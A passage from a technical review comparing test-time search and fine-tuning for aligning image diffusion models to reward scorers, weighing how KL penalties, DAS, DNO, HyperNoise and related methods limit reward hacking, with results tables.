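|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| OCR | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| OCR | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

At the same GenEval score, all three held-out scores fell without the penalty, but only Aesthetic fell with it, and by much less. This is good evidence that the penalty can do more than delay hacking. Neupane and colleagues also found that, at a fixed reward, adding a KL penalty made training more robust to hacking, although their own method balanced reward and diversity better.

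The mathematics suggests how both findings could be right. Let p* be the reward-tilted distribution and p any other distribution with the same average reward. The identity that Dai and Du use then gives

KL(p‖p_base) = KL(p*‖p_base) + KL(p‖p*).

The last term is drift that adds no reward, and an effective KL penalty removes it. The other term on the right is the least drift that can produce that much reward, so no KL penalty can reduce it without lowering the reward. At equal reward, a penalty should therefore prevent damage that is only a by-product of training, such as a loss of variety that does not raise the score, but it should do little about a flaw that the reward model scores highly.

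This would explain Liang and colleagues' result best for preference rewards, where the favoured style itself earns the score. The explanation is only partial, because they saw the worst hacking with rewards like GenEval, and Flow-GRPO evidently reached 0.95 on GenEval without such hacking. The strength of the penalty may account for the rest. Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant throughout training, whereas a weaker penalty might only slow the drift.

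Penalties can also limit gains. He et al. found that after 2,000 steps, GenEval reached only 0.81 with an ordinary KL penalty, compared with 0.94 without it. HPSv3 was much better with the penalty, at 10.17 against 6.91, but these runs cannot settle the question of delay because their rewards differ.

A strong penalty can also block real improvements. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. After GRPO training, the model succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty and 27% with β = 0.01, but only 9% with β = 0.04.

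### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch. To choose them, it ranks the batch by the proxy reward and by two other scorers, Aesthetic and ImageReward, then penalises the images that rank much higher on the proxy than on the other two. GARDO also increases the advantage of good images that differ from the rest of their group, and it periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model.

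After 2,000 steps on GenEval, GARDO and unpenalised GRPO both scored 0.95, but GARDO had higher HPSv3 (9.27 versus 6.73) and diversity (24.95 versus 15.60). This is further evidence that regularisation can reduce hacking at equal reward, although GARDO's HPSv3 was still below the base model's 9.70. Aesthetic and ImageReward scores also recovered, but this is weaker evidence because training had used both.

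Replacing the reference model gradually loosens the tie to the base model. Suppose the penalty applied to every image and training converged before each replacement. After k rounds the result would be proportional to

p_base(x)·exp(k·r(x)/β),

which is what a single round would give with a penalty k times weaker. GARDO's OCR run does show signs of slow drift. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, OCR accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60.

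Zhu and colleagues instead make the penalty stronger for images with higher rewards, where hacking is more likely. They measure drift from the base model with guidance, because its unguided images are worse and a penalty that pulls towards them could itself reduce quality. Their method raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.93, and all five held-out scores finished slightly above the base model's. Several of those scorers share a backbone, but this is one of the best results for regularised fine-tuning.

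Another option is to train on a second reward that measures what the main one doesn't. When Liang and colleagues added HPSv2.1 to GenEval, the images kept richer backgrounds and hacking started later. Hacking still came to dominate if training went on long enough, so they also recommend stopping training early.

### Real and preferred images as a restraint

Good example images can also hold a model in place. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, using a method called FlowDPO that learns directly from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected images. Its loss for one pair is

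−log σ(−β(Δ_w − Δ_l)),

where Δ_w is the change, relative to the base model, in the network's prediction error on the preferred image, and Δ_l is the change on the rejected one. Only the difference counts. The loss is the same if the error falls by 1 on the preferred image and rises by 1 on the rejected one, or if it rises by 1 and 3. FlowDPO can therefore succeed by its own measure while the network gets worse at both images.

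In a toy experiment, the base model produced points on a curved surface, and the assumed human preferences favoured two bumps on it. With β = 1, FlowDPO put 92% of points in the preferred regions, but none were still on the surface. With a KL penalty, 87% of points were on the surface but only 52% were in the preferred regions. When Han and colleagues instead added ordinary training on the preferred examples, the figures were 89% and 92%, so the added training kept nearly all of the gain in preferred points.

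The advantage was less clear with real images. The following scores are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on pairs chosen for text accuracy, measured at the model's usual guidance strength.

| Training | OCR (target) | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| FlowDPO with training on preferred images | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 |
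| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |
| Training on preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |

ThermoDPO, Han and colleagues' method, adds a penalty for prediction errors on the preferred image. Both the KL penalty and the preferred images prevented most of FlowDPO's damage and increased the target score. Yet Han and colleagues still saw a noticeable loss of image quality when FlowDPO was used with either restraint, which these scores barely reflect. Training only on the preferred images gave the best held-out scores and a smaller gain in OCR. That fits the earlier suggestion that learning from a fixed set of good outputs gives a model fewer chances to find new loopholes.

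Developers can also use real images to help prevent reward hacking. Liu, He and Li (2026) describe one method, DDRL, in their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. It adds KL(p_data‖π_θ) to the loss, where p_data is the distribution of real images and π_θ is the model's distribution. This term, called forward KL, reverses the order of the usual KL penalty. Minimising it means making the real images as probable as possible under the model, which is roughly what ordinary training does. According to the survey, DDRL's developers tested it with more than a million GPU hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations, and found that the real images were critical for preventing reward hacking at that scale.

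KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose half of all real images show indoor scenes, and the base model reproduces the real distribution. If a fine-tuned model makes only indoor scenes but is otherwise unchanged, the usual KL penalty is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while forward KL is infinite. Now suppose instead that half of the fine-tuned model's outputs are strange images that never occur in the data, and the other half are normal. Then forward KL is 0.69 nats and the usual KL is infinite. A forward KL penalty based on real data should therefore be better at preserving variety, and the usual penalty better at preventing new kinds of flaw, so there is a good case for using both.

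*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) also found forward KL more effective than the usual reverse KL. But it studied robot control, where the risks of drifting from the original model may be quite different.

### Where the damage sits

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, developers can check whether it has learned to hack the reward. If a flaw appears in 1% of images, a test of 300 images has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Generating those images takes ten minutes at two seconds each, whereas a noise search that takes five minutes per image would need 25 hours. Developers can also test several checkpoints and release one from before the images got worse.

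Such tests can miss flaws that appear only on unusual prompts or settings. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the same FlowDPO model scored 0.93 on OCR at a guidance strength of 2 and 0.70 at 4.5. A developer who tested only one setting could misjudge how the model behaves at the other.

If the reward used in a per-sample search is faulty, the developer can turn the search off, and the next image will come from the base model as usual. Developers can also test a search procedure in advance, but the results apply only to the reward, step count and restraint they tested. Running the search for longer in effect creates a different generator. Because the search optimises each image afresh, somebody also has to check the images as they are generated.

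As a practical check, developers can keep the unoptimised image from the same starting noise and return it if the optimised image has a lower held-out score. This check takes very little compute, but it would miss any flaw that the held-out scorer shares with the proxy. It also makes the held-out scorer part of the selection, so developers would need another measure to evaluate the check.

Fine-tuning is also often reversible. Both Zhu et al. and He et al. train only adapters, small sets of weights added to the original network, and removing an adapter restores the base model. This does not fix copies that others have already downloaded, or later models trained on the flawed model's images.

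Developers can also check a fine-tuned model for lost diversity before release by generating a large batch of images. With test-time search, they would have to compare images across many requests, after users had already received them.

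## Direct comparisons in image generation

When both methods use the same base model and reward, test-time search usually gets better held-out scores than fine-tuning. Part of that advantage seems real, but only a few carefully restrained searches show it. Much of the rest comes from searches that barely raised the reward and so had little chance to hack it.

### How DAS works

The best evidence for search comes from Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, who introduced DAS. It aims at the reward-tilted distribution and denoises several candidates in parallel, usually 4 to 16. At each step, the program does the following:

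1. For each candidate x_t, it estimates the finished image and computes r̂(x_t), the reward of that estimate.
2. It moves the centre of the next denoising step from μ_t(x_t) to μ_t(x_t) + σ_t²·(λ_{t−1}/α)·∇r̂(x_t), then adds the usual random noise to get x_{t−1}.
3. It gives each new candidate a weight, w.
4. It draws the next population in proportion to the weights, so that good candidates multiply and poor ones disappear.

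The weight is

w = [p_base(x_{t−1}|x_t)/m(x_{t−1}|x_t)]·exp((λ_{t−1}·r̂(x_{t−1}) − λ_t·r̂(x_t))/α),

where m is the probability of the step with the gradient's nudge included. The exponential favours candidates whose estimated reward has risen. The ratio in front charges for the nudge, because p_base is low for a step that the base model would rarely take. On average, the logarithm of this charge is the KL divergence between the nudged step and the ordinary one. Plain gradient guidance follows the reward without any such charge.

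But resampling only compares the candidates with each other. If the gradient pushes all of them towards the same flaw, they all get about the same penalty and the flaw survives. DAS's guarantee applies as the number of candidates approaches infinity, and 16 is far from that.

The factor λ controls what Kim and colleagues call tempering. It starts at 0, so the reward has no influence at first, when the image is mostly noise. After s steps, λ is (1 + γ)^s − 1. With their usual γ of 0.008, it takes almost 90 of the 100 steps to reach 1. They prove that tempering never raises an upper bound on the sampling error, but not that it lowers the error itself.

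Their experiment is more persuasive. When they optimised the Aesthetic score without tempering, the held-out ImageReward was low even with 32 candidates. With tempering, four or eight candidates were enough for high scores on both rewards. Both versions targeted the same distribution, so a good target distribution doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking during search.

The target distribution was also very permissive. For the Aesthetic score, Kim and colleagues set α to 0.01, which makes an image e¹⁰⁰ times as probable for each extra point. A perfect sample from that distribution might well be badly hacked, so DAS's good results may come as much from approaching the target gradually and stopping short of it as from the target itself.

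### DAS against fine-tuned models

Kim and colleagues compared DAS with DDPO, AlignProp and TDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.5. They trained each fine-tuned model for 200 epochs and tested all the methods on unseen prompts. They plotted the target reward against two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and two measures of diversity. Readers can therefore compare the methods at similar target rewards, which few studies allow.

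When Aesthetic was the target, the fine-tuned models mostly had high target scores but poor held-out scores and little diversity. Plain guidance methods had low target scores but good held-out scores and high diversity. DAS did well on all the measures.

With PickScore as the target, DAS beat the fine-tuned models on every measure. It raised PickScore from 0.220 to 0.256, HPSv2 from 0.284 to 0.303 and ImageReward from 0.41 to 1.06, while the average perceptual distance between images fell only from 0.662 to 0.647. More compute didn't seem to cause hacking either. PickScore and the held-out HPSv2 both rose as the population grew from 1 to 128 candidates, and DAS stayed ahead of best-of-n on both.

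Another of their experiments compares the methods at more similar rewards. Each method was limited to 1,024 Aesthetic scores, from which it had to learn a substitute scorer to optimise. The fine-tuning method, SEIKO, uses AlignProp with a KL penalty. UCB and Bootstrap are two ways of building the substitute scorer.

| Method | Aesthetic (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
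| SEIKO-UCB (fine-tuning) | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS-UCB (search) | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap (fine-tuning) | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS-Bootstrap (search) | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

The gap in ImageReward is very large given how similar the target scores are. SEIKO-Bootstrap also had a lower Aesthetic score, the target, than DAS, so a higher Aesthetic score can't explain its poor images. However, it may have optimised much harder against its substitute scorer and gained little real Aesthetic score because the substitute was inaccurate on the images SEIKO-Bootstrap produced.

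Fine-tuning did not always do so badly. In a test that rewarded small JPEG files, DDPO cut the average size from 116 to 84 kilobytes and DAS cut it to 71. Both methods kept the CLIP score at 0.26 and lowered the perceptual distance to 0.62, although another diversity measure favoured DAS.

### Was the fine-tuning restrained properly?

Basic DDPO and AlignProp have no KL penalty, so a fair test also needs a regularised fine-tuned model. Kim and colleagues included AlignProp with a KL penalty, and it hacked the reward almost as badly as the version without one. But the penalty seems to have had the same small coefficient as DAS, 0.01. At that value, moving 100 nats from the base model lowers the objective only as much as one Aesthetic point raises it. Runs with the penalty still ended in unrecognisable images, and Kim and colleagues used checkpoints from before the collapse. Flow-GRPO, with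 a better-tuned penalty, kept its held-out scores much closer to the base model's, so the AlignProp baseline probably underestimates how well regularised fine-tuning can work.

Their own explanation is that fine-tuning is mode-seeking, meaning the model settles on a few of the target's peaks and misses the others. In a toy model whose target had several separate clusters, fine-tuning missed some of them. A network trained from scratch found them all, provided that its design included the gradient of the target, but a pretrained network with the same design still missed some. All the networks had the same target, so the lost diversity came from how training approached it. A pretrained model at first produces samples only where the base model does, so it may never find the other clusters.

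Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning method, DAV, avoids much of this problem. It uses a test-time search to find high-reward images, trains the model to make those images more probable, and repeats the process with the updated model. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for diverging from the original model. In the Aesthetic experiments described earlier, Lee and colleagues also ran the search on top of the finished models.

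| Method | Aesthetic (target) | ImageReward | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL, then search | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| DAV, then search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

In the same experiments, DAS reached an Aesthetic score of 7.22 with an ImageReward of 1.07. DAV-KL had a similar ImageReward and a slightly lower Aesthetic score. DAV scored much higher than DAS on Aesthetic, while its ImageReward stayed at the base model's level. Changing the weights therefore does not always produce the large gap seen between DAS and ordinary fine-tuning. However, both DAV models lost some diversity, while DAS lost none.

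The last two rows give direct evidence on whether search adds hacking. Searching on top of a fine-tuned model raised the Aesthetic score by another 1.1 to 1.7 points but hardly changed ImageReward or diversity. These results show no sign that optimising each output made the images worse, though a single held-out scorer could miss a good deal.

### DNO's reward against tuned models

DNO searches much more aggressively than DAS, and Tang and colleagues showed that it can compete with fine-tuning on the target reward. They optimised one reward at a time on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with their regulariser on.

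| Method | Time on one GPU | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 seconds per image | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| SPIN | about 20 hours of training | 6.25 | 0.276 | 22.00 |
| DDPO | about 56 hours of training | 7.18 | 0.287 | – |
| AlignProp | about 12 hours of training | 8.94 | 0.330 | – |
| DNO | 3 minutes per image | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 minutes per image | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
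| Best-of-n | 10 minutes per image | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |

SPIN learns from a fixed set of preference data and doesn't query the reward, so its low scores are expected. DNO matched DDPO's Aesthetic score in three minutes but was slightly behind AlignProp after five. These results come close to the theoretical prediction that a strong enough search will at least match fine-tuning, and a longer search might have closed the gap. Longer searches would have taken a lot of time, though, since just 144 five-minute searches take as long as AlignProp's 12 hours of training.

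The comparison can't show which method hacks more, because it includes only the rewards each method optimised. Hacking could account for a lot of the high scores of both DNO and AlignProp. Tang and colleagues tracked held-out rewards for DNO, but not for the fine-tuned models.

### Large and small reward gains on FLUX

Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) report a wider set of comparisons in *HyperAlign*. They tested a trained network that steers a frozen model against baselines that include both test-time searches and fine-tuned models, with HPSv2 as the reward. They used 50 denoising steps throughout and 1,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. The results for FLUX.1-dev, a large recent model, are as follows.

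| Method | HPSv2 (target) | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3072 | 0.2651 | 1.023 | 6.18 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.3114 | 0.2668 | 1.124 | 6.02 |
| ε-greedy search | 0.3115 | 0.2662 | 1.077 | 6.17 |
| FreeDoM (guidance) | 0.2970 | 0.2672 | 0.842 | 5.93 |
| DyMO (guidance) | 0.3004 | 0.2714 | 1.062 | 6.17 |
| DanceGRPO (fine-tuning) | 0.3527 | 0.2341 | 1.135 | 6.71 |
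| MixGRPO (fine-tuning) | 0.3460 | 0.2499 | 1.240 | 6.76 |
| SRPO (fine-tuning) | 0.2917 | 0.2624 | 0.833 | 6.06 |

DanceGRPO's CLIP score fell sharply, which suggests that its images followed their prompts less well. Because HPSv2 is built on CLIP, this fall is fairly strong evidence of hacking. Best-of-20 kept its CLIP score, but it gained only 0.0042 on HPSv2, about an eleventh of DanceGRPO's 0.0455, so the comparison doesn't show that search is safer.

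If DanceGRPO's CLIP score had fallen in a straight line as HPSv2 rose, it would have been about 0.262 when HPSv2 reached best-of-20's level of 0.311, much closer to best-of-20's CLIP score of 0.267. The true gap might be even smaller, since hacking often starts slowly, or there might be no gap. Measuring the CLIP score of an early DanceGRPO checkpoint with an HPSv2 of 0.311 would show the actual gap, if any.

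DanceGRPO also looks more harmful when measured by CLIP than by the other scorers. Its ImageReward and Aesthetic scores rose above the base model's, and its ImageReward score was slightly higher than best-of-20's. People might find its images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt.

The guidance methods FreeDoM and DyMO both lowered HPSv2, the reward they were supposed to raise, and so did one fine-tuning method, SRPO. These three methods therefore did not over-optimise HPSv2 in any useful sense, regardless of what happened to their images.

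Xie and colleagues also measured diversity by making 50 images for each prompt. The average perceptual distance between them was 0.538 for FLUX, 0.466 for DanceGRPO and 0.390 for MixGRPO. MixGRPO lost less CLIP score than DanceGRPO but more diversity, so the two losses don't always go together. This test had no search baseline, and search can reduce diversity too. *SwiftExplorer* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared DyMO with a version of it that explores more widely. At similar target scores, the features of DyMO's images were more tightly clustered.

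### Why a weak search can look safe

In most hacking experiments, true quality rises at first and falls later. A method that gains little reward stops before the fall, even if quality would drop sharply with more optimisation. For example, let g be the gain in proxy reward, and suppose that true quality changes by 2g − g² under fine-tuning and by 2g − 2g² under search. For the same gain in reward, quality is always lower under search. But if search gains only 0.25 in reward and fine-tuning gains 1.8, quality rises by 0.375 with search and by 0.36 with fine-tuning. Search looks slightly safer, although fine-tuning would have raised quality by 0.44 if it had stopped at a gain of 0.25.

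A method can get good held-out scores because it resists hacking, keeping true quality high while the target reward rises a long way, or because it optimises so little that the target reward hardly rises. Held-out scores therefore mean little without the target reward beside them. Fine-tuning can look safe because it has optimised too little, as in the comparison between Null-TTA and TDPO, where the fine-tuned model had gained little on the target reward.

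Best-of-n limits hacking, because best-of-20 can make a flaw at most 20 times as common as it is in the base model. Fine-tuning has no such limit and could put the flaw in every image. This is a good reason for a developer who wants only a modest improvement to choose best-of-n. But the limit applies equally to rare improvements. It comes from the small number of draws, so it doesn't carry over to DNO or other gradient searches.

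### Closer matches on Stable Diffusion v1.5

Xie and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where several searches reached about the same HPSv2 score as fine-tuned models. The table below pairs these searches with the fine-tuned models.

| Method | HPSv2 (target) | CLIP | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2500 | 0.2745 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| DyMO (guidance) | 0.2944 | 0.2901 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
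| DanceGRPO (fine-tuning) | 0.2925 | 0.2748 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| ε-greedy search | 0.2737 | 0.2821 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| SPO (fine-tuning) | 0.2741 | 0.2599 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| FreeDoM (guidance) | 0.2779 | 0.2822 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion-KTO (fine-tuning) | 0.2824 | 0.2809 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

DyMO and DanceGRPO are the most useful pair to compare because both raised HPSv2 a lot. Their ImageReward scores were the same, but DyMO followed prompts better by both CLIP and GenEval. However, DyMO also optimises the match between image and prompt, so part of its lead comes from a better objective. A developer could add a similar term to DanceGRPO's reward. DyMO is also slow, at 162 seconds per image compared with 3. DanceGRPO's training took 216 GPU hours, about as much GPU time as generating 4,800 images with DyMO.

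The ε-greedy search, Ramesh and Mardani's noise search, has no such extra term, and it beat SPO on CLIP, ImageReward and GenEval at almost the same HPSv2. This would be strong evidence for search if both methods had optimised HPSv2 equally directly. Xie and colleagues state that all the methods used HPSv2 as the reward model, but SPO normally trains its own reward models for the separate denoising steps, and Diffusion-KTO learns from preference data, so HPSv2 may be closer to a held-out score than a target for them. The pattern also doesn't hold between FreeDoM and Diffusion-KTO, because Diffusion-KTO, the fine-tuned model, had a much higher ImageReward.

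In all three pairs, search did better than fine-tuning on GenEval and CLIP, though only barely on CLIP in the last pair. Search plausibly has a small advantage in following unusual instructions, because it works on the actual test prompt. None of the pairs suggests that search hacked HPSv2 more than fine-tuning did.

DanceGRPO's results also differed greatly between the two base models. It gained about as much HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 as on FLUX, but its CLIP score didn't fall on Stable Diffusion. As with ReNO on SD-Turbo, the weaker base model probably left more room for real improvements. On FLUX, more of the gain may have come from exploiting errors in the scorer. The base model can evidently matter as much as the choice between search and fine-tuning.

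### The conflicting results for DAS

In Xie and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, DAS lowered even its target score, HPSv2, from 0.2500 to 0.2387. CLIP fell from 0.2745 to 0.2420, and ImageReward fell from 0.11 to −0.45. In its developers' tests with PickScore as the target, DAS had improved every preference score they measured.

Other groups' results support the developers of DAS. Lee and colleagues got a high Aesthetic score from DAS with no loss on ImageReward. Kim and colleagues, who developed Null-TTA, found that DAS raised PickScore and all three held-out scores. They used the official DAS code with 100 denoising steps, as its developers had, whereas Xie and colleagues used 50.

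Tempering could make the number of steps matter, but it doesn't seem to explain why the images were clearly worse than the base model's. If Xie and colleagues kept γ at 0.008, λ would have reached only about 0.49 after 50 steps, so the reward would never have had its full influence. That should have kept the images close to the base model's.

A badly chosen α is a more likely cause. DAS needs an α that suits the scale of the reward, and its developers used 0.01 for Aesthetic but 0.0001 for PickScore, whose values are much smaller. If α is too small, the gradient can push candidates far from anything the model normally produces, which damages the image and can lower even the target score. The run also took only 25 seconds per image, about eight times as long as ordinary sampling. That suggests the population was small, so damaged candidates would have been less likely to be discarded.

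AlignProp's result in the same tests is also odd. Its HPSv2 score was 0.2501, almost the same as the base model's, although Tang and colleagues list 0.330 for it. So the problem affected a fine-tuning baseline too, and neither figure is a good guide to what the method can do. Rerunning DAS with 100 steps and an α tuned for HPSv2 would show whether the settings caused the problem.

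## Learned steering of a frozen model

In most comparisons between search and fine-tuning, the methods differ both in whether they optimise each output separately and in whether they change the generator's weights. When DDPO's images are worse than those from DAS, either difference could be the cause.

A developer can train on the reward without changing the generator by training a small network to steer it. The network replaces the generator's usual random input noise with noise that leads to a higher reward. HyperNoise, from Eyring and colleagues, is one such method. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces another, Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), which works without the reward's gradient. Like fine-tuning, both methods amortise the optimisation across outputs, but they leave the generator unchanged, as test-time search does.

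| | Generator's weights frozen | Generator's weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate optimisation for each output | Best-of-n, DNO, ReNO, DAS | Weight updates for a single prompt |
| Amortised | HyperNoise, NPO | DRaFT, AlignProp, DDPO, Flow-GRPO |

ReNO and HyperNoise both steer a frozen generator, so comparing them tests the effect of amortising the search. HyperNoise and DRaFT are both amortised, so comparing them tests the effect of changing the generator's weights. Each comparison is fair only if the two methods optimise the same reward under similar restraints and reach a similar reward level.

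The top-right combination would update the weights for one prompt at test time and discard the update afterwards. It would not have to compromise between prompts, and it could make images that the frozen model cannot, so without a strong penalty it should have more scope for reward hacking than any other combination.

### How HyperNoise changes the noise

Eyring and colleagues designed HyperNoise for one-step generators. A network f reads the noise z and the prompt and computes a change to the noise, and the frozen generator g then makes its image from z + f(z). Training minimises the average of

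½‖f(z)‖² − r(g(z + f(z))).

The reward's gradient passes through the generator to f only during training. After that, each image needs one pass through f and one through the generator, which takes 0.3 seconds on SANA-Sprint instead of 0.2. Eyring and colleagues build f from the generator's own layers plus LoRA weights, a common kind of adapter. They initialise f to output zero, so training starts from the base model's ordinary images.

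The term ½‖f(z)‖² approximates the KL divergence between the new noise and Gaussian noise. The exact divergence is

E[½‖f(z)‖² + Tr(J) − log|det(I + J)|],

where J is the matrix of rates at which f's outputs change with its inputs. Eyring and colleagues drop the last two terms because they are small when f changes slowly with z. If f never changes by more than L times the change in z, the dropped terms come to at most about NL²/2, where N is the number of noise coordinates. But training does not enforce any limit on L.

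The dropped terms matter because they penalise moving different noise vectors closer together, which makes images more alike. SANA-Sprint's noise has 32,768 coordinates. If f shortened every noise vector by 10%, the true KL would be about 340 nats, but the simplified penalty would be only 164. If f mapped all noise to the same point, the true KL would be infinite, but the simplified penalty would still be finite.

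The penalty is still strict for a reward on an ordinary scale. Since f could leave the noise unchanged, changing it lowers the loss only if the gain in reward exceeds the average of ½‖f(z)‖². For a gain of 2 points, the typical change can have a length of at most about 2, while the noise vector has a length of about 181. ReNO's penalty on the length of the noise sets no such limit on how far the search can move.

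Direct fine-tuning of a one-step generator usually lacks a KL penalty because the divergence is hard to compute. Flow-GRPO's formula for it requires random denoising steps, which a one-step generator doesn't have. Eyring and colleagues describe no penalty for their fine-tuned baseline, so their comparison varies the regularisation as well as where the optimisation happens.

### Making everything red

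Eyring and colleagues first tried a reward that is easy to hack: redness, the red value of the image minus the average of its green and blue values. They trained SANA-Sprint on 30 prompts with this reward and tested it on four others, for a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car. They used ImageReward to check whether the images still matched the prompts.

HyperNoise made the images redder with little loss in ImageReward score. The fine-tuned model's score fell much more as redness rose, and its pictures stopped looking like ordinary images. Both methods trained the same number of weights. Eyring and colleagues had to fine-tune at a tenth of HyperNoise's learning rate, because at the higher rate the model produced pure red images after a few training steps.

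This comparison tracks quality as the reward rises, so a difference in optimisation pressure can't easily explain the result. But it doesn't show that freezing the weights was responsible, because unrestrained DNO also uses a frozen generator and still turned a black duck white. The penalty on f probably explains much of the result.

### GenEval scores under the same reward

In the main experiments, Eyring and colleagues used a weighted sum of four scorers: ImageReward, PickScore, the CLIP score and HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. They took the weights from ReNO and used the same sum for HyperNoise, direct fine-tuning, best-of-50 and ReNO itself. They trained on about 70,000 prompts, none from GenEval, and tested on GenEval.

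| Method | SD-Turbo | SANA-Sprint | FLUX-schnell | Seconds per image on SANA-Sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Direct LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.67 | – | 0.2 |
| HyperNoise | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | – | 15 |
| ReNO, 50 iterations | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 30 |

Searching separately for each output does not always lead to more hacking. ReNO searches this way, and it had the highest held-out scores on all three generators. It follows the gradient of the same reward as HyperNoise and the fine-tuned model, and it constrains the noise less than HyperNoise does, yet its images followed the prompts better than theirs did. Only fine-tuning left the model worse than it started.

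HyperNoise achieved between 45% and 57% of ReNO's improvement, depending on the generator. The shared network missed some improvements that a separate search for each output could find. This resembles the amortisation gap in autoencoders, but here the gap appears in a measure of real quality. At this level of optimisation, the extra reward available to a search was therefore evidently not all error.

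Eyring and colleagues don't list the rewards that the methods reached, so the fine-tuned model may have pushed the proxy much higher than ReNO did. ReNO ran for fifty iterations, which may have been too few for its images to deteriorate. GenEval checks objects, colours and positions but not whether a picture looks natural, and two of the optimised scorers, CLIP and ImageReward, already reward prompt-following. Four scorers together are also probably harder to hack than one. The result shows that search isn't always worse than fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which is more prone to hacking when both reach the same reward.

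The fine-tuned model's GenEval score fell from 0.67 with one denoising step to 0.62 with four, while the base model's rose from 0.70 to 0.73 and HyperNoise's from 0.75 to 0.77. All the training used a single step. A plausible reason for the drop is that each extra step passes the image through the damaged weights again, whereas HyperNoise changes only the starting noise.

The size of the adapter also had a surprising effect.

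| LoRA rank (larger means more trainable weights) | Direct fine-tuning | HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

With HyperNoise, a small adapter limited the changes but removed most of the benefit. In direct fine-tuning, the smallest adapter did the most damage, although it might be expected to hack less because it has less capacity to learn a scorer's intricate errors. Perhaps a small adapter can learn only crude tricks that apply to every prompt, while a larger one can also learn improvements that depend on the prompt. This is only a guess without the rewards each adapter reached.

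HyperNoise slightly reduced the diversity of the images. Across 50 images for each GenEval prompt, the average perceptual distance fell from 0.608 to 0.592, and the similarity between image features rose from 0.780 to 0.825.

HyperNoise does not always avoid hacking either. When Xie and colleagues tested it on SD-Turbo with one step, HPSv2 rose from 0.272 to 0.311 and ImageReward from 0.56 to 0.87, but the CLIP score fell from 0.269 to 0.255. On FLUX-schnell, CLIP rose slightly, but HPSv2 gained only 0.006. The SD-Turbo result resembles DanceGRPO's on FLUX, even though HyperNoise leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

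### Noise Policy Optimization

HyperNoise needs a differentiable reward. NPO needs only scores, so it can optimise things like file size or the shape of a protein. Its network is a small flow model that turns Gaussian noise into the noise that the generator receives. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The network produces a batch of noise vectors, and the frozen generator makes an output from each.
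2. The program scores the outputs and subtracts the group's average score to get an advantage, A.
3. It mixes fresh noise into each noise vector and trains the network to predict the direction back, with a weight proportional to A. Noise that led to above-average outputs becomes more probable, and noise that led to below-average ones becomes less so.
4. It adds a penalty, λ‖v − v_ref‖², where v is the network's prediction and v_ref is the prediction of a flow that leaves Gaussian noise Gaussian.

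The penalty approximates the KL divergence from ordinary noise. Shin and colleagues compared NPO with two direct fine-tuning methods, Flow-GRPO and FAV-B, which also had restraints and about the same number of trainable weights. FAV-B estimates the reward's gradient from the scores of slightly altered outputs. The table shows the results on SANA-Sprint with four denoising steps, averaged over five runs.

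| Reward and method | Target reward | ImageReward | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic: base model | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Aesthetic: FAV-B | 6.22 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Aesthetic: Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
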